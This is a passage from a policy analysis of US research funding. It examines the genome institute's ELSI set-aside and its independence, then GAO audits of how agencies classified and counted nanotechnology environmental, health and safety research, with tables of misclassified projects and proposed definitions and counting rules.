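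Reviewers can protect a critical proposal from being judged unfairly, but they cannot make the director fund it. Juengst himself reported that, after the program turned toward policy, staff had to defend historical and philosophical studies at increasing length, even once they had been peer reviewed, before the institute would fund them.

The best evidence for independence comes from cases where ELSI scholars made genome research slower or more expensive. In 1995, experts convened by the program and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that scientists reusing stored tissue get new consent from the donors or obtain a waiver. Many researchers objected to the cost and delay, but the recommendations later became the basis for many standard consent procedures. The same year, it emerged that most of the DNA for the first human genome sequence would come from one person. Scientists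 on the project saw no great problem, since they had removed the donor's name. ELSI scholars pointed out that the name might become known, exposing the donor and the donor's relatives to discrimination, and the agencies agreed to recruit more donors under a new consent procedure. An outside commission might have reached the same conclusion, but probably after the scientists' plans had become harder to change.

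### A profession with one main funder

Some scientists thought the money would attract people who had little to contribute. A senior NIH official asked Watson in 1990 why he wanted to subsidize the "vacuous pronunciamentos" of self-styled ethicists, and others called the program welfare for underemployed philosophers. Bioethics scholars feared instead that the money would draw their colleagues away from more pressing problems in medicine and leave them professionally indebted to the genome project. The Council for Responsible Genetics, a public interest group, decided not to apply for grants to keep its views independent.

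The program created a profession, and in 2000 the evaluation group counted the new community of ELSI researchers among the program's main achievements. It is much less clear whether relying on the institute's money has softened the field's conclusions. Juengst pointed out that scholars who are refused a grant, or who refuse to apply for one, have biases too. He suggested watching for systematic differences between the views of funded and unfunded scholars. That would test directly for dependence, but the evaluation group relied mainly on publications, citations and examples of influence, which cannot show whether funding affected scholars' views.

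Dependence also makes it hard to find an outside evaluator, because when one institute pays for most of the work in a field, the people who know enough to judge its program will often have received its money. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist at Georgetown University, chaired the evaluation group while the institute was funding a bioethics database at Georgetown. The group's report lists the database under Walters's name and praises it as heavily used. The group still criticized the program. It found that the best-known study of genetic discrimination, which other articles had cited 138 times, had drawn criticism for its methods, and that there was little rigorous evidence on how often such discrimination occurred.

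### Can the research stay inside the institute?

Dolan and colleagues ask whether a set-aside in the genome institute's own budget can produce science policy in the public interest. They argue that ELSI researchers need to be independent of the science they study and of financial pressure from its sponsors, because their work is meant to serve the public.

They then consider what the sponsor wants. In its strategic plans, the institute aims to bring genomics into medicine, which will require thousands of people to volunteer for studies, clinics to adopt new tests and patients to accept them. A funder with these aims may give low priority to research with no clinical use. As possible evidence, they cite the evaluation group's finding that few projects looked at the broader social effects of genetic knowledge. They add that few of the advisory bodies that took over the working group's policy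 role were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

From this they conclude that agencies outside NIH should make national science policy, but they would leave the research grants where they are. Before the program existed, policymakers had almost no literature on the social effects of a new technology to draw on, and the set-aside paid for one. They would also make someone clearly responsible for turning the findings into policy. If that job falls to grantees, the program should train and support them for it.

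The argument is weakest where it links the institute's interests to the gaps in its grants. Dolan and colleagues say only that those interests may partly explain the gaps, and they leave a new review of the grants to others. The evaluation group had a more ordinary explanation. NIH's standard application suited large surveys and clinical studies better than a philosopher working alone, and special calls for proposals on cystic fibrosis and cancer had filled the program with clinical projects. But the institute issued those calls, and a funder can shape a field this way without rejecting a critical proposal. In 2020, 32 percent of the institute's ELSI money went to research that the program itself had initiated.

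The case for making policy outside the institute is stronger, although outside bodies have their own problems. Congress created a biomedical ethics committee in 1985, but it collapsed over abortion before issuing any reports. The health secretary's committee on genetics lasted only until 2011, while the ELSI grants continued. Before it closed, that committee used ELSI research in a report that became part of the evidence in the Supreme Court case against Myriad Genetics over gene patents. Dolan and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the institute pays for the research and someone else decides what to do about it.

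Their article came partly from the Center for ELSI Resources and Analysis, which the institute has funded since 2019. This is slight evidence that scholars with ties to the institute's funding could publish doubts about its influence, but it is not evidence about research the institute never funded.

### What to measure besides the percentage

Anyone who models a new category on the genome set-aside should also require the agency to record how it selects projects. The record should show how much of the money went to projects that applicants conceived themselves, who appointed the reviewers, and how often the director departed from their ranking. The last figure would have helped settle the argument over Juengst's defense. A list of the subjects that Congress had named but the program had not yet funded would have revealed the gap on patents much earlier.

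Someone also needs to be responsible for making use of the results. The law could require an office outside the funding agency to respond publicly to the findings by a deadline, while leaving researchers free to publish without anyone's approval. Judging the research only by the findings that change policy would push researchers toward small, safe recommendations. If the office rejected a finding, it would have to explain why, and Congress could examine the explanation.

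Someone other than the agency and its grantees should choose the evaluators, and the program should pay for evaluation from the start. The group that reported in 2000 could not tell whether the education projects had taught their audiences anything, because no project had adequately tested its results. The group also asked the two agencies to set up a permanent joint group to check on progress, but they never did.

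## Defining the category: research on risks and research that uses the technology for safety

The genome institute runs separate grant competitions for ELSI research, but the nanotechnology agencies have to sort projects of many kinds into categories. The amount they appear to spend on risk therefore depends on how the risk category is worded and which other categories could include a project that only partly fits it.

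### When environmental research meant cleaning up

At first the National Nanotechnology Initiative had no budget category for EHS research. From fiscal year 2001 to 2004, the agencies sorted much of their work into nine "grand challenges," most of them fields where officials expected nanotechnology to be useful, such as medicine, energy or robotics. The ninth was "Nanoscale Processes for Environmental Improvement." In its budget supplement for fiscal year 2004, the initiative described this work as developing cleaner manufacturing, removing contaminants from air and water, and measuring pollutants continuously. It added, in a single sentence, that it was also crucial to learn more about the environmental, social and health implications of nanotechnology itself.

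The supplement's example of such research came from Lehigh University. Researchers there injected iron particles, averaging less than 100 nanometers across, into groundwater polluted with the industrial solvent trichloroethylene. The iron reacts with the solvent to form less harmful substances. In a field test at an industrial site, the particles reduced contaminant levels by up to 96 percent.

This was applications research because it used nanoparticles to clean up a hazardous solvent. But the method also puts highly reactive iron particles into the ground, and a study of where they go and how they affect the organisms living there would be implications research. The supplement gave results for the solvent but none for the side effects of the iron.

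Under the grand challenges, an agency could have filed both studies under environmental improvement. Sensors and filters against dangerous chemicals also fit under a grand challenge on detecting and protecting against chemical, biological, radiological and explosive threats. The initiative had a separate funding line for education and research on societal implications. Anyone who wanted to know in 2003 how much the government spent on studying nanotechnology's risks would have had to pick out the relevant projects from at least two headings.

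### How the wording changed from 2004 to 2007

The 2003 act required program component areas, and in December 2004 the agencies replaced the grand challenges with seven such areas. Six covered developing the technology, including materials, devices, instruments and manufacturing. The seventh, "societal dimensions," covered topics from school materials to ethics. Under it, the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Strategic Plan* (2004) listed research "directed at environmental, health, and safety impacts of nanotechnology development" and the assessment of those risks. The area's overall definition referred to implications for society "including benefits and risks," so a program manager could easily have counted cleaner drinking water among the benefits.

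Environmental improvement lost its budget category in this change. The plan still named it as a field of application, with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) working on the detection, cleanup and prevention of pollution, and the occupational safety institute working on detection, monitoring and control. But the agencies reported their spending by component area, and none of the seven areas was for environmental applications. The planners do not seem to have expected this to be a problem, since they wrote that the new areas "underlie virtually all the former grand challenge areas."

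Public concern about the risks was growing, and in fiscal year 2005, according to GAO, the agencies agreed to report EHS research separately from education and the other societal subjects, though both stayed in the same component area. The $37.7 million for 2006 comes from this separate reporting. For this reporting, the interagency subcommittee defined EHS research as work with the "primary purpose" of understanding and dealing with health and environmental risks "posed by this technology," so a project counts only if studying risk is its main aim.

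In December 2007 the agencies split societal dimensions into two component areas, one for education and societal questions and one for "environment, health, and safety." The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Strategic Plan* (2007) defined the second as research "primarily directed at understanding the environmental, health, and safety impacts of nanotechnology development," together with "corresponding risk assessment, risk management, and methods for risk mitigation."

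This definition was clearer than the 2004 plan in two ways. The word "primarily" put the primary-purpose test into the definition itself, and the new ending showed that research on protecting people from nanomaterials counts, as well as research on whether the materials are toxic. But only the word "corresponding" limited the risks to those of nanotechnology. A manager with a project to develop a sensor for toxic gases could read "methods for risk mitigation" and conclude that the project belonged there. The definition did not mention applications research or explicitly exclude it.

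Officials also blurred the difference in public descriptions of the work. A White House fact sheet on the 2006 budget, *National Nanotechnology Initiative*, noted that the occupational safety institute had joined the initiative and put both kinds of research in a single phrase, "implications and applications of nanotechnology for health and safety in the workplace." The initiative's web page *Environmental, Health, and Safety Issues* mentioned research "to better protect public health and the environment," a description that also fits research on water filters.

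### What the auditors found in 119 projects

Five senators asked GAO to review the agencies' EHS research. The Woodrow Wilson Center, home of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, had already questioned the accuracy of the reported figures. The auditors worked from June 2007 to February 2008 and focused on the five agencies that accounted for 96 percent of reported EHS funding in fiscal year 2006. Those agencies had reported 119 projects.

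GAO auditors judged each project independently of the agency's label, using documents such as abstracts and grant applications. When a label looked questionable, they discussed it with agency officials and changed their own judgment if the officials could support the label. The results for each agency were as follows.

| Agency | Projects reported as EHS research | Amount reported (millions of dollars) | Projects not mainly about risk | Amount not mainly about risk (millions of dollars) |
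|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 66 | 21.1 | 20 | 6.4 |
| NIH | 18 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | 4.3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| EPA | 10 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 37 | 22 | 6.5 |

GAO gives the size of the error as "about 18 percent" in some places and "about 20 percent" in others because of rounding. The 22 projects were 18.5 percent of the 119, and their $6.5 million was 17.6 percent of the $37 million. The auditors used 18 percent when they discussed the money in detail, and rounded it to about 20 percent, or one-fifth, in their summaries. They also rounded $6.5 million up to "about $7 million." Applying the rounded 20 percent to $37.7 million gives $7.5 million, which is $1 million more than the auditors found.

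Without the 22 projects, EHS research would have been about 2.4 percent of the roughly $1.3 billion nanotechnology total instead of 2.9 percent. Because the government rounded to whole numbers, its published figure would have dropped from 3 percent to 2 percent.

Nearly all of the error came from NSF, where 30 percent of the reported money went to projects that were not mainly about risk. At the other four agencies together, such projects received $0.1 million out of $15.9 million, or less than 1 percent. NSF also reported more than half of the government's EHS spending, so the accuracy of the whole category depended heavily on how its program managers read the definition. The bookkeeping was mostly sound, since four of the five agencies gave GAO totals equal to or higher than the ones the initiative had published, and EPA's was only slightly lower.

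Many of the NSF projects used nanotechnology to filter water or gases, or to clean up polluted soil and water. One of the occupational safety institute's projects was developing nanotechnology-based sensors to detect toxic gases in the workplace. GAO explained the problem more precisely in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in April 2008 than in its report, saying that such projects dealt with hazards "not related to nanotechnology."

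GAO checked only the projects that agencies had already labeled as EHS research. It did not search the thousands of other nanotechnology projects for risk research that agencies had filed elsewhere. The $6.5 million is therefore an estimate of the money wrongly included, not of the net error in the total. GAO also described the 22 projects by type but did not list them, so outsiders could not check its judgments.

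### Why managers chose the nearest heading

GAO blamed most of the errors on the change of categories and did not accuse anyone of padding the figure. Many of the 22 projects had begun under the grand challenges, which included a separate heading for environmental improvement. The new scheme dropped that heading while the grants were still running. Program managers at NSF and the occupational safety institute told the auditors that they had put the projects under EHS because no other category was more closely related. The lack of instructions for dividing a project between categories also contributed to the errors, particularly for NSF's large research centers.

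The managers' explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the scheme had another category that could have included most filters and sensors. "Nanoscale devices and systems" covered research that applies nanoscale science "to create novel, or to improve existing, devices and systems," which would include water filters. NIH used this category for its research on drug delivery, which serves health at least as directly as a water filter serves the environment. If NIH had followed NSF's reasoning, it could have reported much of its cancer work as health and safety research, and the EHS total would have been far larger.

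EPA's figures are also some evidence that managers could avoid the mistake. GAO accepted all ten of EPA's projects, although the 2004 plan had listed cleaning up pollution as part of the agency's interest in nanotechnology. EPA reported 82 percent of its nanotechnology research budget as EHS research and the other 18 percent under other headings. The auditors did not report whether that 18 percent included cleanup research, but any such research was probably there.

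The trouble came from mixing two ways of sorting projects. Most of the component areas were defined by what researchers were making or studying, such as a material, a device or an instrument, while the EHS category was defined by the purpose of the research. A water filter therefore fitted one category as a device and seemed to fit the EHS category as an environmental project. The EHS definition excluded it, since a filter project is not mainly about the risks of nanotechnology, but a manager who went by the name "environmental, health, and safety" would include it. A name such as "risks of nanotechnology" would have been harder to misread.

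The name was even more misleading at the occupational safety institute, because everything the institute does concerns workers' safety. The institute reported all its nanotechnology research as EHS research, so it counted studies of the hazards of nanomaterials together with projects that used nanomaterials to detect other hazards. The resulting error was small only because the institute funded few projects of the second kind.

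### Relevant research that the total left out

The published total also omitted research that did bear on risk. From 2004 through 2007, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carried out 15 projects on the possible health risks of nanomaterials in products it regulates. One examined whether nanoscale titanium dioxide in sunscreen can pass through the skin, and another examined toxic and immune reactions to nanoparticles that might be used in drugs. These projects seem to fit the definition of EHS research as well as anything in the official total. They were missing because FDA had no research budget, paid for the work from its operating funds, and did not generally track what it spent on nanotechnology.

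The omissions at NIH and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had a different cause. Both agencies reported relevant research under other component areas, as the primary-purpose test required, because its main aim was not to study risk. NIH's research on drug delivery produces information on how toxic the carrier particles are, whether they build up in the body and how they interact with cells. NIST develops ways to measure the size, shape and chemical composition of nanomaterials. Toxicologists need these measurements to know what they are testing.

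Only the FDA omission was an error under the official definition. The agencies could have corrected it by counting the FDA projects, and recent crosscuts do include FDA. The NIH and NIST omissions were a drawback of using a strict test. Dropping the test would create a bigger problem, because almost any careful study of a nanomaterial's properties might someday help a toxicologist, so the category could expand to include much of the initiative.

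In its table, GAO credited NIST with two projects worth $2.4 million, about 3 percent of the agency's nanotechnology research. In its comments on the draft, NIST called the audit fair and balanced but complained that the auditors had not made clear how much larger its "EHS-enabling" research was. The complaint was reasonable, but NIST gave no figure for that research in its letter. GAO could not supply one for the government as a whole, because the agencies did not systematically track such work as related to EHS. The government's own wider count for 2006, which included research relevant to risk but not mainly about it, was $68 million.

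An audit has to check both the projects an agency included and the ones it left out, because errors of each kind can offset each other in the total. Suppose an agency wrongly includes a $300,000 filter project under the EHS heading and wrongly leaves out a $300,000 study of sunscreen. Its total is correct, but a regulator looking there for risk research will find the filter project instead of the sunscreen study.

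### The White House's objection to more guidance

GAO recommended that OSTP, together with OMB and the initiative's coordinating office, give the agencies better guidance on reporting research that is mainly about risk. OSTP's director, John Marburger, wrote in a letter of March 3, 2008, that he generally agreed with GAO's findings, which is how GAO summarized the letter, but he rejected the reasoning behind the recommendation.

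Marburger argued that the crosscut was "open to reasonable, different interpretations," because it is hard to determine how much basic research relates to risk. He wrote that the agencies already had extensive guidance, perhaps more than for any other area of federal research, and that the government relied on the expert judgment of program managers. He agreed in principle that accurate reporting helps with planning, but he did not think "marginal differences" in agencies' reporting would harm the coordination of EHS research, and he pointed out that GAO itself had found the coordination effective.

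He was largely right about coordination. Sixteen agencies took part in a working group on nanotechnology's environmental and health implications, which met often and through which they planned joint grant competitions and workshops and lent each other staff. Officials who already know each other's projects can work together without an accurate government-wide total. GAO also found that the 97 projects that were actually about risk generally matched the priorities set by the agencies and the working group. GAO had justified its recommendation by warning that an inaccurate inventory could not ensure well-directed research in the future, but its own findings only modestly supported that warning.

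Marburger's argument is much weaker on the accuracy of the figure. People can reasonably disagree about how to classify a large NSF center that studies both new materials and their toxicity, but a toxic-gas sensor clearly falls outside the reporting definition, which required the risk to be one "posed by this technology." "Marginal" also understates 30 percent of NSF's reported EHS money. Marburger called the guidance extensive and detailed, but he also wrote that it was based on the definitions of the component areas, which did not mention applications.

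He also left out members of Congress, who could not attend the working group's meetings and so relied on the published total. GAO released its audit on April 24, 2008, eight days after the House hearing on whether to require that 10 percent of the nanotechnology budget go to this category. Under such a rule, mislabeled projects like NSF's would have counted toward the legal minimum.

GAO traced the errors mainly to a missing category but recommended better guidance rather than a new category. Guidance directing NSF to move its filter research to "devices and systems" might have been enough to correct the EHS total, but Congress would still have had no way to see how much the agencies were spending on environmental applications.

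The Department of Health and Human Services agreed that GAO had done what it was asked. But it thought the auditors, having found applications projects mislabeled as implications research, could have paid more attention to whether implications research was adequately funded. An accurate total doesn't settle that question, but it lets people debate it using the right number. The number they were using in 2008 was roughly a fifth too high for the projects GAO had checked.

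OSTP agreed to discuss the agencies' reporting at future subcommittee meetings. GAO later closed the recommendation as "not implemented" after finding that OSTP and the coordinating office had issued no new guidance on how to report research that is mainly about EHS risks.

### Naming what does not count

The history suggests that a definition of safety research should name the kind of work that does not count, and that the reporting scheme should give that work its own category. The nanotechnology agencies never did both at once. Under the grand challenges, applications had a clear category, but it also included some research on implications. After 2004 the agencies meant the EHS category for implications research, but they had removed the category for environmental applications without telling managers where to report them.

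A definition following the rule might read: "Research counts if its main aim is to learn whether nanomaterials can harm people or the environment, or to prevent such harm. Research that uses nanotechnology against any other hazard does not count, and agencies must report it under environmental and safety applications." A program manager could then start by asking where the hazard comes from. The following examples, some of them hypothetical, apply this definition.

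| Project | Source of the hazard | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Testing how the size of inhaled nanoparticles affects their toxicity | Nanomaterial | EHS research |
| Using iron nanoparticles to clean polluted groundwater | Pollutant | Applications |
| Tracking where those iron particles go afterward | Nanomaterial | EHS research |
| Building a nanotechnology sensor for toxic gas | Gas | Applications |
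| Building a sensor for nanoparticles in workplace air | Nanomaterial | EHS research |
| Building a water filter from nanomaterials | Pollutant | Applications |
| Testing whether the filter releases nanoparticles into the water | Nanomaterial | EHS research |

The two sensor projects show why the exclusion has to depend on the hazard a project addresses rather than on a list of subjects. A rule that excluded all sensors would remove work that the agencies badly needed. Their working group had made methods for detecting nanomaterials in the body, the environment and the workplace its top priority in measurement research, and GAO accepted eight projects of that kind as EHS research.

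Giving applications their own category also has a political use. Agencies like credit for environmental work, and a manager who can report a filter under a respectable heading has less reason to stretch the definition of risk research. Officials may still add the two categories together and announce a large sum for "safety and the environment." But if the tables show both amounts, any reader can subtract the applications from the total, which nobody could do with the $37.7 million.

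The definition also needs to state who must report. FDA's missing projects show that a correctly worded category can still omit relevant work if only agencies with research budgets fill in the form. The requirement should cover any agency that studies the risks, whichever account pays for the study. Agencies also need written instructions for grants already under way when the categories change. The managers of the old environmental projects had to choose a new heading on their own, and many chose the one with the most similar name.

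## Counting projects that have more than one purpose

Even with a clear definition of risk research, some projects are hard to count because they also serve other purposes. A single grant may pay for a university center to develop new nanomaterials in one laboratory and test their toxicity in another. A chemist may build an instrument that manufacturers can use to check quality and toxicologists can use to measure exposure. Whoever compiles a safety total has to decide how much of each such grant to count.

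### Three counting rules

Under the primary-purpose test in the official EHS definition, a project's funding counts either in full or not at all. Apportionment divides a project's funding among categories, so a center that spends 40 percent of its grant on toxicity tests adds that amount to the safety total. Under whole-agency attribution, officials count all of an agency's research on the technology as safety research because safety is the agency's mission.

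The primary-purpose test is the simplest to apply project by project, but its errors are unlikely to cancel out over many projects when risk research is a small part of the field, because most mixed projects will then be mainly about something else. If ten centers with $10 million each spent 20 percent on toxicity, they would spend $20 million on risk research, and the test would count none of it.

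Apportionment would count the full $20 million, but only if someone knew the 20 percent share. Grantees often don't track spending by purpose. In the National Science and Technology Council's *Federal R&D Reporting Model* (2016), a guide for agencies that report research spending, a federal education research agency said its grantees did not have to report how much of a large grant went to each type of research. A program manager then has to estimate the percentage, and outsiders can't check that estimate from an abstract.

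### How the agencies counted in fiscal year 2010

GAO's 2012 audit of nanotechnology EHS research shows all three rules being used in one published total. It covered seven agencies that together provided 93 percent of EHS funding in fiscal year 2010.

When only part of a project concerned the risks of nanotechnology, NSF and NIST reported only that part of the funding as EHS research. NSF did this for 18 projects and NIST for two.

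NIH put each project into a single category, and its officials cited two policies as the reason. NIH does not let its staff divide one project's funding among component areas, and the nanotechnology initiative requires each agency's component areas to add up to its nanotechnology total. The second policy prevents an agency from counting the same grant in full twice, but it would allow a split, so the all-or-nothing counting comes from NIH's own rule. Large grants with several subprojects can still be spread across component areas, because NIH classifies each subproject separately.

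The occupational safety institute and FDA still used whole-agency attribution. If a project included other kinds of research, the institute separated out the nanotechnology part and reported all of it as EHS research. FDA reported all its nanotechnology research in support of regulation as EHS research. Officials at both agencies said their missions matched the EHS category. The match is only rough, because the institute also does applications research and FDA has to judge whether drugs work as well as whether they are safe.

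The table below applies these practices to a hypothetical $10 million center that works on both new materials and their toxicity, under a grant with no separate subprojects.

| Rule | Agencies using it in 2010 | Counted if 40% of the work is on toxicity | Counted if 60% is on toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary-purpose test | NIH | $0 | $10 million |
| Apportionment | NSF, NIST | $4 million | $6 million |
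| Whole-agency attribution | Occupational safety institute, FDA | $10 million | $10 million |

The official definition did not specify whether "research" meant a whole grant, a subproject or a share of the money, so it did not settle which agency was right. A toxicity study inside a materials center is primarily about risk even if the center is not, and NSF could therefore defend reporting part of the center's grant. NIH could defend leaving the grant out by applying the definition to the grant as a whole.

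Shared costs raise the same difficulty. The occupational safety institute told GAO that it left some support for shared services and facilities out of its reports to OMB because it was hard to assign parts of that support to a component area. So although the institute counted all its nanotechnology projects, it did not count everything it spent on them.

### What GAO found in 236 projects

The seven agencies gave GAO lists totaling 236 EHS projects, worth $91.4 million in all. Two analysts separately read material such as abstracts and progress reports, judged whether each project met the definition, and then discussed the cases on which they disagreed. They generally asked agencies to explain questionable projects and changed their judgment if the explanation supported the label.

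In 2008 GAO ruled projects out of the category, but in 2012 it was more cautious and called such decisions "inherently subjective." Its analysts labeled 43 projects "not clearly" EHS research, either because they could find no risk research in them or because they could not tell whether risk was the main focus.

| Agency | Projects reported | Amount reported (millions of dollars) | Projects not clearly about risk | Amount not clearly about risk (millions of dollars) | Share of the agency's amount |
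|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 58 | 27.7 | 3 | 1.3 | 5% |
| NSF | 49 | 27.1 | 20 | 10.0 | 37% |
| EPA | 32 | 17.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 5% |
| Occupational safety institute | 49 | 9.8 | 2 | 0.1 | 1% |
| FDA | 29 | 5.3 | 9 | 1.5 | 28% |
| NIST | 11 | 3.4 | 6 | 1.8 | 53% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 236 | 91.4 | 43 | 15.5 | 17% |

The 43 doubtful projects made up 18 percent of the total number and 17 percent of the money, or $15.5 million. GAO said that risk was not the primary purpose of some of them, such as projects on cleaning up contamination, detecting pathogens and medical imaging. Others were harder to judge. Some studied nanotechnology-based drugs, and GAO could not tell how much of the research concerned the drugs' safety and how much concerned their effectiveness. The figures therefore do not show that the agencies misreported $15.5 million.

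Treating the result as a range is safer. The seven agencies funded $76.0 million of EHS research if none of the doubtful projects belonged in the category, and $91.4 million if all of them did. Removing the doubtful money from the published crosscut would lower the EHS share of nanotechnology funding in 2010 from about 5 percent to about 4 percent.

Even the range leaves out some possible errors. For the 20 apportioned projects, GAO asked only whether at least some of the work was mainly about risk. It did not verify the percentages, which officials said were up to the program staff. An NSF manager could have assigned half of a center's grant to EHS research when the correct share was a tenth, and the project would still have passed GAO's check.

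The 18 percent is almost the same as GAO's figure for 2006. But the second time, the auditors used a lower threshold for flagging a project, so the match does not show that reporting was equally bad in both years. The number of projects also depends on what an agency counts as a project. GAO let each agency decide, then merged some entries, such as 14 supplementary NIH grants that it counted with their main grants. The share of the money is the better measure because merging entries does not change it.

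### Why some agencies had more doubtful projects

Thirty-nine percent of the money that NSF and NIST together reported was in doubt, compared with 6 percent at the other five agencies. NSF alone accounted for almost two-thirds of all the money in doubt.

NSF officials told GAO that they had reported projects with some relevance to risk, not only those whose main aim was to study it. This test is much broader than the official one, and many projects can meet it at an agency that funds basic research in many fields.

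NIST's difficulty probably came from its measurement work, because the crosscut had a separate component area for instruments and measurement. GAO found that some measurement projects could have gone under either that area or EHS, and that agencies used different criteria to choose. In 2008 NIST had complained that its "EHS-enabling" research went unrecognized, so by 2010 it may have started to report some of that work as EHS research.

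The occupational safety institute, EPA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission exist mainly to protect people or the environment, and most of the nanotechnology research they fund starts from a possible hazard. Their managers therefore have fewer close decisions about how to classify projects. The institute's whole-agency rule led to only $0.1 million of doubtfully classified spending, even though its mission also includes applications.

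The same rule worked badly at FDA, where it was doubtful whether 28 percent of the money belonged in the category. The Department of Health and Human Services, FDA's parent department, pointed out that the law requires the agency to evaluate a drug's safety and effectiveness in relation to each other, and said both affect the drug's overall impact on health. That is a sensible way to regulate drugs, but it means much of FDA's research will not fit a category limited to risk. Whole-agency attribution is safe only when an agency's mission is about as narrow as the category.

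NIH is also a large science agency, yet only 5 percent of its money was doubtful. Putting each project in one category may have helped, since a strict rule keeps many borderline projects out of the total. But GAO did not examine NIH projects reported under other headings, so it could not say how much risk research the rule had excluded. Finding out would be a large job, because NIH's keyword search covers more than 50,000 projects a year. The all-or-nothing approach also let in some money by mistake, because in two large grants NIH had included subprojects that were not about nanotechnology.

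The two agencies that apportioned project funding had the highest shares of money in projects that GAO doubted belonged in the category. This isn't good evidence against apportionment, because GAO didn't test whether the percentages were right. Apportionment could have made NSF's total more accurate if its managers had first asked which part of each project was meant to study risk.

### Budget authority, obligations and late figures

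The agencies also reported different budget measures. Budget authority is the legal power to commit federal funds, which Congress usually grants through an appropriation. An obligation is a commitment of those funds, such as a grant award or a signed contract. An outlay is the payment, which may come years later.

Suppose Congress gives an agency $10 million in 2010 and allows two years to commit it. The agency awards grants worth $6 million in 2010 and $4 million in 2011. Its budget authority was $10 million for 2010 and nothing for 2011, while its obligations were $6 million and then $4 million. Both series are correct, but a table that takes 2010 from the first and 2011 from the second shows $14 million for a $10 million program.

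The National Nanotechnology Initiative (2011) described the 2010 figures in its budget supplement as "actual investments." According to GAO, the supplements did not specify whether such figures were budget authority or obligations. OMB officials told GAO that agencies reported budget authority, but officials at the seven agencies generally said they had reported obligations. OMB's requests for the 2007 to 2009 figures had not specified either one, and its request for the 2010 figures asked for budget authority.

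Mixing two budget measures made a fall in FDA's EHS research funding look like an increase. FDA reported obligations of $6.5 million for 2009, but budget authority of $7.3 million for 2010, because it did not yet have that year's obligations. The published tables therefore showed an increase of $0.8 million. FDA later told GAO that its 2010 obligations were $5.3 million, which was $1.2 million less than in 2009.

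The economic stimulus law of 2009, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, made comparison harder. The government published the stimulus money for nanotechnology separately from regular funding. Of this $511 million, $12 million, or 2.3 percent, was for EHS research, compared with about 4 percent of regular nanotechnology funding that year. Adding the stimulus money to regular funding therefore increases the amount for EHS research but reduces its share.

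For 2010, OMB did not ask agencies for their stimulus spending, but NSF included its stimulus money in the published figures. NIH and NIST left theirs out. Together the three agencies committed $131.2 million of stimulus money to nanotechnology that year, including $8 million for EHS research at NIH. NIST had reported all $43.4 million of its nanotechnology stimulus funding as 2009 spending, although it committed $37.4 million of that in 2010.

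Some figures published as "actual" were estimates. The occupational safety institute had to submit its 2010 figure earlier than usual and later gave OMB a corrected one. In February 2012 the initiative's website still showed the original estimate. The table below compares the published EHS figures for 2010 with those the agencies gave GAO.

| Agency (millions of dollars) | Published | Reported to GAO | Difference | Main reason |
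|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 20.0 | 27.7 | +7.7 | Published figure left out stimulus money |
| Occupational safety institute | 8.5 | 9.8 | +1.3 | Published figure was an estimate |
| EPA | 17.1 | 17.6 | +0.5 | Budget authority published, obligations given to GAO |
| FDA | 7.3 | 5.3 | −2.0 | Budget authority published, obligations given to GAO |
| NSF, NIST and Consumer Product Safety Commission | 31.0 | 31.0 | 0 | |
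| Seven agencies | 83.9 | 91.4 | +7.5 | |

The published total for the whole government, $90.2 million, is close to GAO's $91.4 million only by coincidence. The published total includes $6.3 million from the Departments of Defense, Energy and Agriculture, which the audit did not cover, and this offsets most of the money missing from the seven agencies' figures.

GAO's *Need for a Government-Wide Budget Classification Structure for Federal Research and Development* (1977) had already proposed that agencies report research to Congress in one standard measure, obligations, using categories that did not overlap. Obligations suit a safety category better than budget authority because they show what an agency committed to research. But they arrive later, as FDA's did, so the publisher has to be willing to revise a table after printing it.

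### The missing instructions

In February 2012 the agencies' only written guidance was still the definitions in OMB Circular A-11. The definitions did not explain how to decide whether a project was "primarily" about risk, or where to report environmental and health applications. They also did not cover drug effectiveness, measurement research or how to divide a project among several areas. The agencies had handled these points differently.

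Officials told GAO that the interagency working group on environmental and health implications had regularly discussed how to report EHS research while it was preparing a new research strategy, published in 2011. But for the strategy, OMB had collected a separate, wider set of figures that explicitly included research whose primary purpose was not to study risk. Managers therefore could not learn from those discussions what belonged in the yearly crosscut. Although GAO did not draw this connection, the discussions may even have added to the confusion, since NSF's practice of counting anything with some relevance fits the wider request better than the crosscut's definition.

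OMB had written rules for overlapping categories before. *Section 84—Character Classification (Schedule C)* (2002), part of an earlier edition of the circular, told agencies to use the class with the lowest code number when spending fitted more than one of the main budget classes. A new research laboratory therefore counted as construction instead of research. If a state could use a grant for either investment or current expenses, the agency had to put the whole amount where it expected most of the money to go. The same document had one line for nanotechnology, with a definition but no rule for mixed projects.

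The lowest-number rule is arbitrary, but two officials who apply it to the same laboratory will get the same answer. A similar rule for EHS research would have made the agencies' figures comparable, although it could still have excluded much risk research from the total.

In the 2012 report, GAO repeated its 2008 recommendation for better guidance, which OSTP never carried out. GAO also recommended that OSTP coordinate work on performance measures for EHS research and on estimates of what the needed research would cost. OSTP neither agreed nor disagreed. GAO also closed these two recommendations as "not implemented".

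In June 2016 an official of the nanotechnology initiative told GAO that no cost estimates existed beyond the published breakdown of EHS spending by agency and year. That breakdown records past spending, so it does not show how much money the remaining research needs.

Two months later the National Science and Technology Council, which also publishes the nanotechnology crosscut, issued advice on mixed projects in its general guide to research reporting. The advice covers dividing spending between basic research, applied research, and development. Ideally, a program manager identifies the separate projects within a large program and assigns the money for each. If that is impossible, the manager can use a well-informed percentage, and the agency should write down the reasoning and review it every year. The guide also describes how NASA staff developed if-then statements for classifying projects,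 which they revisit annually.

The same procedure would work for EHS research. If a center has five laboratories with equal budgets and two of them study toxicity, a manager could count 40 percent of the center's grant and record the reason. An auditor could then check the budgets and the laboratories' work. GAO had no comparable way to check the 20 projects that NSF and NIST apportioned in 2010.

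## Was the safety share inflated? The competing figures for 2006

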